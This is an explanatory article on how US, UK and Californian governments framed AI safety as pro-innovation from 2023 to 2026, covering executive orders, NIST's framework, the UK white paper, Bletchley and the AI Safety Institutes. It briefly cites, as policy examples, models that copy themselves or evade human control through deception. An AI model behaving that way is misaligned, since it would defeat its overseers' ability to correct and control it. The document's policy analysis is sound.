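# Pro-innovation framings of AI safety in government, 2023 to 2026

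## What a safety framing is and what it means for one to take hold

From 2023 onwards, governments wrote a growing body of policy for the most advanced artificial intelligence. They wanted the investment and growth that AI promised, but they also wanted to limit the harm it might do. Officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and California mostly responded by describing safety measures as good for innovation, or at least harmless to it, and spoke of trust, proportionate regulation, transparency, security and standards. A framing is the way an official text presents a measure, including what the measure is for and what it will not harm.

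"AI safety" is a loose label for several worries. One is misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm, for instance to write malware. Another is accident, where a system fails although its users meant well. A third is loss of control, where a system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. Some people also count bias, such as a hiring tool that marks down women, while others treat that as a civil-rights question with its own laws. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, takes a broad view. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) now covers intentional misuse, harmful bias, and overriding or shutting down systems that "exhibit undesired behaviour", though the explicit wording on intentional misuse and on overriding systems dates only from a 2024 revision.

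Most of the measures at issue concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators often define these models by the computing power used to train them, because they need a definition that companies can check and courts can apply. They care about capability, but computing power is a rough proxy that is much easier to measure.

### One test, four presentations

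Suppose a developer gives a government laboratory access to a new frontier model a few weeks before release, and the laboratory checks whether the model would help a novice break into a hospital's network. This is pre-deployment testing. A minister could describe this test in at least four ways without changing the staff, the questions or the results.

She could call the test a precaution. Nobody knows how dangerous the model is, so somebody should look before the public bears the risk.

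She could instead argue that businesses and households will not adopt what they do not trust, so testing helps the product sell. Donald Trump applied this reasoning to the government's own software in his first term. In *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020), an order to federal agencies, he wrote that the adoption of AI would "depend significantly on public trust".

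A third option is to frame the test as a security measure that protects hospitals, power grids and military networks from criminals and foreign states. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), for example, presents an order on advanced AI as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States in the lead.

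Or she could present the test as a technical standard, a shared method of measurement like those for electrical goods. Trump did something close to this in the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which paired the development of technical standards with a pledge to "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment" of AI. He treated testing as something the government should make easier for companies so that new industries can grow.

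The choice matters because each description attracts different supporters. Precaution appeals to people who fear severe harm but alarms developers, because it implies that a model might have to be withheld. A company may hand over a model to build confidence but refuse if the office receiving it could block its release. Security attracts defence and intelligence committees, along with politicians who would never vote for something called a safety bill. It also narrows the work, because a laboratory that looks for threats from adversaries has little reason to look for bias. Standards suit engineers and large firms, who already help to write them, and compliance is usually voluntary. Almost nobody objects to describing safety as a matter of trust, probably because it commits the speaker to so little.

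All of that is inference from what each group stands to gain or lose, and clean evidence is hard to find. One suggestive case is the federal office that tests AI models, which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to put the renamed office into law. The new name may have helped, but the same members might also have backed the office under its old name.

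### Orders, statutes, states and white papers

How much a framing requires of anyone depends on the kind of document that carries it.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal departments. Congress does not vote on it, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020 both ended with the standard limits that agencies would act only as far as Congress had funded them and that nobody outside government gained a right to enforce the order in court. An order can still affect private firms indirectly. The 2020 order covered AI that agencies bought as well as AI they built, so it affected their suppliers.

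A statute is an Act of Congress. It needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it or it reaches an end date set in its own text. The notes reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* list Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, as revoked on 20 January 2025, while the AI statute that Congress enacted at the start of 2021 is still law. A president also cannot change the wording of an Act by order. A 2026 order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported, only in official communications and non-statutory documents.

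American states also make their own laws, and a state as large as California can affect developers well beyond its borders. Federal law or policy can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by statute. A president has weaker tools but can pressure states, as Trump did over their AI laws in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

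British governments often introduce a policy with a white paper, a non-binding document that sets out what ministers intend to do, commonly before they bring a bill to Parliament. Ministers developed Britain's "pro-innovation" approach to AI through papers of this sort, starting with a policy paper in July 2022.

### Four tests

A framing can appear in a speech and be dropped by the following week. Four tests give a rough measure of whether it has taken hold.

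The weakest test is whether a government uses the framing's language in a text it stands behind, such as a law, an order, a white paper or a summit declaration. Passing this test alone proves little, because official wording is easy to adopt.

The next test is whether a duty or instrument backs the wording, which means asking who has to do what and what happens to them if they don't. Voluntary guidance scores low at first, but it can become binding later. The standard American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, wrote for voluntary use. Colorado's legislators then required businesses that deploy AI to run a risk-management programme in line with it or a comparable framework. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, traces this in *Incentives or Obligations?* and adds that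 courts already use the NIST framework to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Colorado has since revised its approach, so the original duty is not settled.

The third test is whether there is an institution with staff and money. CAISI passes only in part, because its budget is unsettled. The committee that voted to put the office into law also put off possible changes to its funding, Roll Call reported.

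The last sign that a framing has taken hold is that it survives a change of government or is copied elsewhere. The OECD's definition of an AI system has been copied widely, and the OECD counts the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among the bodies that use it. Survival is harder to judge when officials change a name. If the same laboratory keeps testing the same kinds of model under a new title, the measure has survived without the framing.

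These tests don't reveal why a government chose its words. Official texts show that officials adopted a framing, but rarely whether advocates persuaded them, companies preferred that version to a stricter one, or a party wanted to distinguish itself from its rivals. Party politics is sometimes explicit, as in the December 2025 order on state laws, where Trump called Biden's AI policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". More often, several motives could explain the same wording. A company's lobbyist and a safety researcher can both ask for "standards", and the published document will look the same whichever of them the minister listened to.

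### "Trustworthy" AI before 2023

The people who wrote AI policy in 2023 inherited the word "trustworthy", and with it the argument that safety helps adoption.

Trump's order of February 2019 already contains most of the later vocabulary. Two of its five principles for American leadership in AI concerned standards and public trust, and he justified trust as a means "to fully realize the potential of AI technologies". He also gave NIST 180 days to produce a plan for technical standards to support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems.

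Three months later the OECD adopted its principles. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records the signatories as the organisation's 36 members at the time, the United States among them, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The five principles cover:

- inclusive growth and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
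- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The preamble makes the OECD text a forerunner of the later framings. In it, member governments described trustworthiness as a key factor in the spread of AI, asked for policy that "preserves economic incentives to innovate", and hoped to make trustworthiness something firms would compete on. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force, though the organisation expects adherents to do their best to follow it.

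In December 2020 Trump applied the word to the government itself, in an order that set nine principles for federal uses of AI, among them that systems should be "safe, secure, and resilient". One principle looks surprisingly close to a control measure. It told agencies to test their applications regularly and keep some means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" any that did not work as intended. Each agency also had to list its uses of AI, compare them with the principles, and fix or retire the ones that fell short. But the order excluded the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, AI research, and AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, and it placed no duties on private developers.

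Within weeks, Congress put the word "trustworthy" into statute through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. One of the initiative's purposes, listed in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), is to "lead the world in the development and use of trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The Act created a coordinating office, a committee of agencies and an outside advisory committee, required a yearly budget proposal for the whole initiative, and set the initiative to end after ten years. Congress also told NIST, in a passage reproduced in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021), to work on a voluntary risk-management framework for trustworthy AI within two years.

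NIST published it on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after that deadline. The NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

1. valid and reliable
2. safe
3. secure and resilient
4. accountable and transparent
5. explainable and interpretable
6. privacy-enhanced
7. fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions. Under "govern", the organisation sets responsibilities and policy across the whole organisation. Under "map", staff work out where a system will operate and what could go wrong. Under "measure", they assess those risks, and under "manage", they decide what to do about them. NIST set no pass mark and no penalty. It used a pro-innovation framing in its press release, reprinted in Dark Reading's *NIST Risk Management Framework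 Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where it promised to cultivate trust and promote innovation while mitigating risk.

Support for this vocabulary came from both parties. Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House Science Committee, introduced the AI initiative with the committee's Democratic chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson. In the House Science Committee Republicans' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Enacted* (2020), he called it a "truly bipartisan effort" and wanted the United States to lead in setting the rules as well as in the technology. The large final majorities for the defence bill are poor evidence of this support, because few members can have had AI in mind. Trump vetoed the bill over the liability of internet companies, the names of military bases and troop withdrawals, according to JURIST's *Senate overrides Trump veto of defense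 authorization act* (2021). The House and the Republican-controlled Senate overrode him by 322 to 87 and 81 to 13, as GBH's *Congress overrides Trump veto of defense bill* (2021) reported.

How each side used the other's work is better evidence. During Biden's term, Congress told the White House budget office to consider the principles of Trump's 2020 order when it wrote guidance on federal AI, according to the federal code as reprinted on the site CustomsMobile. Biden's officials in turn counted the NIST framework as their administration's work, though Congress had ordered it before he took office. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, called the framework the most notable of the administration's early efforts on trustworthy AI.

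The agreement was wide but fairly shallow. It cost private companies nothing, and the two parties could read different things into the word. Neither of Trump's orders mentions bias, though the 2020 order mentions civil rights. Congress included bias among the initiative's research topics, and NIST made managing it one of the seven characteristics. The difference came into the open in July 2025, when the second Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Officials chose to revise the document rather than withdraw it. That January, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), which announced a new order on American AI leadership, had still listed the 2020 order and its aim to "foster public trust" among Trump's achievements.

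## March 2023 to February 2024: the UK's pro-innovation approach

American officials used the word "trustworthy" to argue for AI safety, while British ministers described their approach to regulation as "pro-innovation". The UK Government set out this approach in a policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, on 18 July 2022. Nadine Dorries, then the minister in charge of digital policy, wrote in the foreword that Britain needed a "proportionate, light-touch and forward-looking" framework to keep pace with the technology. She expected it to give businesses the confidence to grow and to raise public trust.

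Under this light-touch approach, ministers asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk uses of AI rather than "hypothetical or low risks", and to try guidance or voluntary measures before anything firmer. They also wanted to regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself. They chose not to adopt a fairly fixed definition of AI like the one in the European Union's draft law, because they thought it would be too coarse and feared it would hinder innovation. Instead, they described AI as adaptive, because it learns from data and often finds patterns that people cannot trace, and autonomous, because it can act without a human directing each step.

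The same day, the government told Parliament that it wanted Britain to be a place where AI companies could "innovate, grow, and flourish", according to the official record, Hansard's *AI* (2022). In an early response, *UK's new pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), the law firm Cooley expected the industry to welcome the light-touch approach but thought the benefit might be small, since many companies would have to follow EU rules anyway. That is a fair point about firms that sell across Europe, though it matters less for a start-up with only British customers.

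### The white paper

Dorries had promised a white paper before the end of 2022. The UK Government published it on 29 March 2023 as *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, under a new prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and a new technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

The government wanted the framework to promote growth through clearer rules and fewer barriers, increase public trust, and strengthen Britain's position as a global leader in AI, including in the new business of auditing AI systems.

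Officials justified regulating AI mainly by arguing that regulation would build trust and that trust would increase adoption, a link Trump and the OECD had also made. They added that product-safety law had already pushed manufacturers to invent safer goods. The link between trust and adoption is sound, but it applies best to risks that customers notice. It gives a minister much less reason to act on a danger that the public has never heard of, or one that falls on people who never bought the product.

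The government also considered the harm that caution could cause. Regulators had told officials that an assessment of AI's risks should include the harm of failing to use it, for example in healthcare. Officials wrote in the white paper that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk rather than intervening in all cases".

The five principles, which build on the OECD's, apply across all sectors:

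- safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably, and organisations should keep identifying and managing the risks
- appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when and how an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions
- fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes
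- accountability and governance: there should be clear lines of responsibility from development through to use
- contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision

Ministers did not put these principles into law, but left existing regulators to interpret them, each in its own field. They ruled out a new AI regulator, saying it would cause confusion and probably conflict with the existing ones. They also wrote that new statutory requirements on businesses "could hold back AI innovation".

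The government expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, unless monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked without it. The duty would have bound regulators, not companies, and a regulator could have met it by considering a principle and deciding that its sector needed no action. The initial approach would also "not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage".

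In the meantime, the government offered companies help. It planned a central team to track risks across the economy and spot conflicts between regulators, and it promised a sandbox, a scheme in which regulators help a company bring a new product to market. Officials cited the financial regulator's sandbox, which had worked with more than 800 businesses and, by their estimate, got them to market 40% faster on average.

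### A hiring tool and the model underneath it

The UK Government illustrated the principles with a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists candidates from their application forms. Such software may discriminate against groups that employers have tended not to hire in the past.

Under the framework, the Information Commissioner's Office (which enforces data protection law), the Equality and Human Rights Commission, and the inspectorate for employment agencies would be encouraged to write joint guidance for firms like this one. They could explain what the firm should disclose about its system, how it should check its suppliers, how it should test for and correct bias, and how a rejected applicant could challenge the result. They could also point the firm to published technical standards, including an international one on bias.

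If the firm ignored the guidance, that alone would have no consequences. The regulators would have to rely on older law, chiefly the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law, and their powers to enforce it vary. The UK Government noted in 2022 that the Information Commissioner can fine a company for breaking data protection law, while the equality commission cannot issue fines for breaking equality law. The medicines regulator has much stronger powers. It can require a manufacturer to take an unsafe medical device off the market, and serious breaches can lead to criminal prosecution. The principles would therefore have more force in a hospital than in a recruitment agency.

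A year later, the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its reply to the consultation on the white paper, described a very similar case in which the hiring tool runs on a foundation model. Foundation models are large models that other companies adapt to many tasks. In the example, an accountancy firm buys a shortlisting tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign developer's model. The developer had trained the model on biased employment records. A rejected candidate, Ms Smith, brings a discrimination claim.

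The law will commonly hold the accountancy firm responsible and, in limited circumstances, the supplier. It will be difficult to hold the developer responsible, although it is probably the company best placed to fix the fault for every customer at once. No regulator would have been responsible for examining the model before its release, asking what data it was trained on or ordering a correction. Hiring is one of the easier cases, because equality law at least covers the outcome. It is hard to name a sector regulator that would have been responsible for finding out whether the same model could help a novice write malware.

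Officials acknowledged in the 2023 white paper that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall directly within the remit of any single regulator. They still thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" because it might stifle innovation. Individual regulators could choose to issue guidance to developers, and the government would monitor the models. It raised one firmer option, requiring developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

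In 2023 the government warned that putting too much responsibility on the developers of foundation models "would hamper innovation". In 2024 it used Ms Smith's case to argue nearly the reverse, that if the law cannot reach the companies most able to prevent harm, other businesses may be reluctant to adopt AI, and innovation would suffer. Both claims are plausible. Placing more responsibility on the developer leaves less with the accountancy firm, so a commitment to innovation does not determine which of them should carry the risk.

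### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

Ministers left company regulation unchanged but set up a new taskforce inside government. They had mentioned it in the white paper as the Foundation Model Taskforce, intended to build British capability and help the country benefit from the technology. Later in 2023 they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and shifted its focus to the risks of the most advanced models.

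Sunak explained the reasoning in a speech on 26 October 2023, saying that "the future of AI is safe AI" and that a country that led in safe AI would attract more jobs and investment. He also promised not to "rush to regulate". He now presented safety as something Britain could be good at and profit from, and hasty legislation as a threat to that.

The government relied on companies to act voluntarily. Ahead of the summit that Sunak had called for the following week, Donelan asked seven frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies, and the UK Government reported that all seven did. Her department also published a list of nine voluntary practices for developers, which included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting models from theft, giving outsiders a way to report flaws, and planning in advance how to tighten safeguards as models grow more capable.

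The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its main result was a joint declaration signed by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters, 2023).

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities". The signatories said that to realise these, people should design and use AI in a way that is safe, and so "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". These principles were familiar, but a newer passage said that companies at the frontier had a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing. The signatories encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities,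 but did not require it.

A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China, which had signed the declaration the day before, is not on the list. The governments and companies agreed that both had a role in testing the next generation of models before and after release.

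To do Britain's share, ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). Its job was to evaluate advanced models, carry out safety research, and share information with other governments, companies, academics and the public. Officials said developers were building systems faster than the state could understand them, and that the institute was there to close the gap.

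The government wrote, "The AI Safety Institute is not a regulator". The Institute would not certify any system as safe, because the government doubted that existing tests could support such a verdict. If its staff found a dangerous capability, they would talk to the developer about a remedy and work with the rest of government, but they could not block a release.

Under this arrangement, the state paid for research on the most dangerous models, and the companies decided what to do with the findings. Ministers could act quickly because they did not need an Act of Parliament. By February 2024 the institute had started testing and had agreed partnerships with its American counterpart and with Singapore. The weakness was that the institute depended on leading companies' pledges of "priority access" to their models, which they could presumably withdraw. This gave it some reason to stay on good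 terms with them, though nothing in the government's account suggests that this had affected its findings.

By this point, the British approach easily passed the first of the four tests for whether a framing has taken hold. It had also made a good start on the third, with a staffed public body. It was weakest on the second, because no company had a new legal duty to make a frontier model safe.

### Binding rules, in time

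Donelan published the government's reply to the consultation in February 2024. In the foreword, she wrote that she had wanted the white paper's approach to be "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety". The emphasis on safety came later. The white paper has "pro-innovation" in its title and treats safety mainly as one of five principles and a source of public trust, while the reply opens with the summit and the institute.

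The more interesting change was in how the UK Government wrote about the most capable general-purpose models. It still thought that, for the large majority of AI systems, regulators should look at how people used them. But one flaw in a general-purpose model could cause harm in many sectors at once, and the legal responsibilities of these models' developers were the least clear. Officials conceded that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and they thought voluntary governance would get harder if many more firms learned to build such systems.

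They therefore made a "pro-innovation case" for binding requirements on a small number of developers. The government would decide which companies to cover by combining the computing power used to train a model with its scores on tests of risky capabilities, and would adjust the thresholds as the technology advanced. The developers might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks under proper corporate oversight, or act against misuse and unfair bias. Officials also listed unanswered questions, including whether some capabilities should trigger limits on releasing a model openly and when it might be necessary to pause development.

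Then they explained what would have to happen first. Ministers would consider legislation only if:

1. existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and the government had found targeted measures that would reduce the risk
2. it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures effectively
3. existing legal powers could not deal with the problem
4. it was confident that binding rules would significantly reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition

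The case for waiting is serious. Rules written in 2024 for that year's models could have gone out of date quickly, and a clumsy threshold might have caught harmless systems and missed dangerous ones. But the conditions are hard to meet in practice. Ministers need evidence from inside the companies to show that voluntary measures are failing, and the institute that collects this evidence relies on those companies for access, so failure might be hardest to prove at the firms that cooperate least.

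The government expected every country to need legislation eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured". It set no date and published no bill, saying only that it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". Sunak's party lost office in July 2024 to Labour, which had promised binding rules.

### The consultation's objections

The government reported three criticisms of the white paper in its own summary of the consultation, and may have softened them.

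The most basic complaint was that the principles were voluntary. Many respondents saw benefits in a statutory duty on regulators. Before the white paper came out, some regulators had told officials that they lacked a legal basis for applying the principles. The UK Government replied that a non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability" while it was still setting up the system, and that it would keep the question under review. This is somewhat convincing as a reason to delay a duty on companies, but less so for a duty on regulators, because the white paper had said that duty would leave them free to use their own judgement.

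Respondents also worried about gaps and overlaps between regulators, and the government did more to address this concern. It recruited a team to assess risks across sectors, planned a register of AI risks and a steering committee of regulators, and promised to review whether regulators' legal powers were sufficient. It also funded a pilot advice service, run by four regulators, for companies unsure which rules applied to them. These measures did not close the gap around general-purpose models, which the government acknowledged and discussed in a full section of its reply.

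The last objection was that the framework relied on existing regulators, which might not have enough expertise in AI. Officials had found potential shortages at many of them. The government announced £10 million to help regulators build skills and tools, and it asked 13 of them, along with the Office for Product Safety and Standards, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. Split evenly, the money would be about £700,000 for each of those 14 bodies. On the same day the government announced £80 million for nine AI research hubs.

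Donelan wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all backed the British approach. Their support shows that the framing had kept developers on side. It is weaker evidence that the approach would protect anyone, because binding rules would have covered these companies.

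## July 2023 to November 2024: "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the United States and abroad

While British ministers were arguing that it was too early to regulate foundation models, President Biden's staff were collecting promises from the companies that built them. On 21 July 2023, Biden appeared at the White House with the chief executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He announced that their companies had agreed to "voluntary commitments for responsible innovation", focused on safety, security and trust, according to The Independent's *Biden says AI leaders committing to building ‘safe, secure and trustworthy’ tech*.

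American officials repeated those three words, usually as "safe, secure and trustworthy", for the rest of Biden's term, but they had taken a few months to settle on the wording. In May 2023, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies to encourage what the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) later described as "responsible, trustworthy, and ethical innovation". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out the July commitments in full, uses "trustworthy" in its title but has "transparent" in its place in the text. Outsiders can check whether a company has been transparent, but trustworthiness is a judgement that a company can claim without doing anything in particular.

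### Eight promises

The White House grouped the companies' eight promises under safety, security and trust. Under safety, the companies would red-team their systems (attack them on purpose to find flaws) and work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments. Under security, they would protect their unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. Under trust, they would mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what each new model could and could not do, prioritize research on bias and privacy, and build AI that helped with problems such as cancer and climate change.

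The red-teaming promise was detailed for a voluntary text. Companies agreed to look closely at whether a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or radiological weapon, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, whether it could copy itself, and what happened when it had access to tools or physical equipment. They also agreed to examine bias. They justified this work on commercial grounds, as essential to building successful products, and cited public confidence and national security in the same sentence.

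The promises were narrower than they sounded. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than any already released, which the White House said included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Read literally, the testing promise would never have applied to a company that always released something slightly weaker. Some promises were also hard to break, since companies only had to "work toward" sharing information and "prioritize" research on societal risks. The promise to publish reports was firmer, because anyone could check whether a company had done so. The pledge to build AI for cancer detection probably took no extra effort, because the companies wanted to do that anyway.

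According to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*, Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, acknowledged that the agreements included no remedy if a company fell short. He added that the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce them.

In September eight more companies signed up to the commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Several mainly sold chips or business software. If the July limit on scope also applied to these companies, many of the commitments would have required little of them.

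In July the White House described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September as a "bridge to government action". The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### Promise and peril

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Its title, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), reused the phrase from the commitments. Biden began the order by writing that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", and that realising the benefits "requires mitigating its substantial risks".

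Eight principles follow:

1. safety and security
2. innovation, competition and collaboration
3. support for workers
4. equity and civil rights
5. consumer protection
6. privacy and civil liberties
7. the government's own use of AI
8. American leadership abroad

Two of the eight principles, the second and the last, are mainly about innovation, competition or leadership. In the second, Biden included stopping dominant firms from using their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against rivals. In the last, he wrote that leadership is measured not only by technical progress but also by pioneering safeguards and promoting them to other countries. Elsewhere, innovation appears as a limit on safety measures. The safety principle ends with a promise to address AI's risks "without unduly reducing its benefits", much as British ministers promised not to dampen innovation unduly.

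He also gave innovation a separate section of conventional measures. Agencies were to speed up visas for AI specialists, launch a pilot scheme giving researchers access to computing power and data, train 500 new researchers by 2025, and add at least four research institutes to the existing 25. The patent office would clarify how far inventions made with AI's help could be patented. These measures might well have helped the industry, but they had little to do with safety. In most of the order, Biden put support for innovation next to safety measures and rarely argued that the safety measures would themselves produce innovation.

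Biden defined more than thirty terms in his executive order, from "agency" to "watermarking", but not "trustworthy", although the word is in the order's title. The nearest thing to an official definition was NIST's list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and Biden told several departments to build on the framework that contained it.

### What companies had to do

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden needed an older statute to reach private developers. He chose the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. To fit the statute, he wrote that the government would collect information to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". A government might collect information about steel for similar reasons, to check that the country has enough and that it is strong.

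Under this power, the Commerce Department had 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". Biden defined these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, work in many contexts, and perform well (or could easily be modified to perform well) at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. His examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing those abilities.

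A company can't easily know all this about a model before training it. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty therefore applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

A developer above the line had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
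- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would need about eleven and a half days at peak speed to perform 10^26 operations, and real training would take longer because it never reaches that peak.

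A company that trained a model above the threshold and found that it gave a novice useful help with a pathogen would have had to report that finding. The reporting rules did not let the department delay the release, set a pass mark or require a fix. It is unclear whether the company had to test for such risks at all. Until NIST issued its testing guidance, the duty covered the results of any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication that the company "has conducted", so a company that had run none would have had no results to report.

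Still, this was a legal duty on frontier developers, and Britain had no equivalent. It let the US government learn about models before their release without relying on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

Other parts of the order could have reached private organisations later, or indirectly. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, but the rules would bind nobody until the department finalised them. Agencies that funded life-science research had to make grant recipients buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screened their orders, a condition that bound anyone who needed the grant. The most ambitious instruction went to regulators of critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security was to build the voluntary NIST framework into safety guidelines for operators such as power companies.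 Within eight months of the guidelines' completion, the White House was to coordinate steps to make some or all of them mandatory, which would have given "trustworthy" legal weight if agencies had followed through.

The rest of the order consisted of instructions to federal departments, most with deadlines of 30 days to 18 months. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying primarily to government, which seems right. A company that trained no frontier models, ran no critical infrastructure and sold nothing to the government could have ignored most of the order.

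### NIST's tasks and the AI Safety Institute

NIST had 270 days to write guidance "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". It had to write generative AI companions to its own risk framework and to a guide to secure software. It also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and write red-teaming guidelines for developers. The Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether a model could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

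Biden gave these tasks to NIST as a whole. In early November 2023, Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST to work on them. In remarks on 17 November that NIST (2023) published, an official said the administration's approach was to combine "ambitious voluntary measures" with standards and the ability to evaluate models. The official's summary left out the binding obligations that the White House had promised in July.

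The institute tested advanced models, wrote guidance and did research. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had helped to drive the order through from the White House. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview published by the Washington think tank CSIS, she said that governments rarely put all three jobs in one office, but that so little was settled about how these models worked that each job had to inform the others. Her head of safety was Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which most chatbot developers now use to train models on people's judgements of their answers.

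Like its British counterpart, the institute was not a regulator. It relied on the cooperation of others and could draw on a consortium of outside organisations. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* reported more than 200 members when Raimondo launched the consortium in February 2024. By July it had 280, including universities, civil society groups, frontier developers and banks.

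On 26 July 2024, the day of the 270-day deadline, the Commerce Department released its companion documents and a plan for promoting AI standards abroad. The institute added a draft guide on preventing deliberate misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, and gave the public 45 days to comment. Kelly said that no agency had missed a deadline in the order. That is an impressive record if accurate, though it covers the documents agencies issued and shows little about what companies did with them.

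Kelly also said that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with the institute on pre-deployment testing. A month later, two of them signed formal agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced on 29 August that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with UK AISI. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which usually record intentions without legal penalties.

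### Safety, trust, adoption, innovation

Raimondo and Kelly justified the institute by arguing that safer products win people's trust, that people adopt products they trust, and that wider adoption pays for and encourages more innovation.

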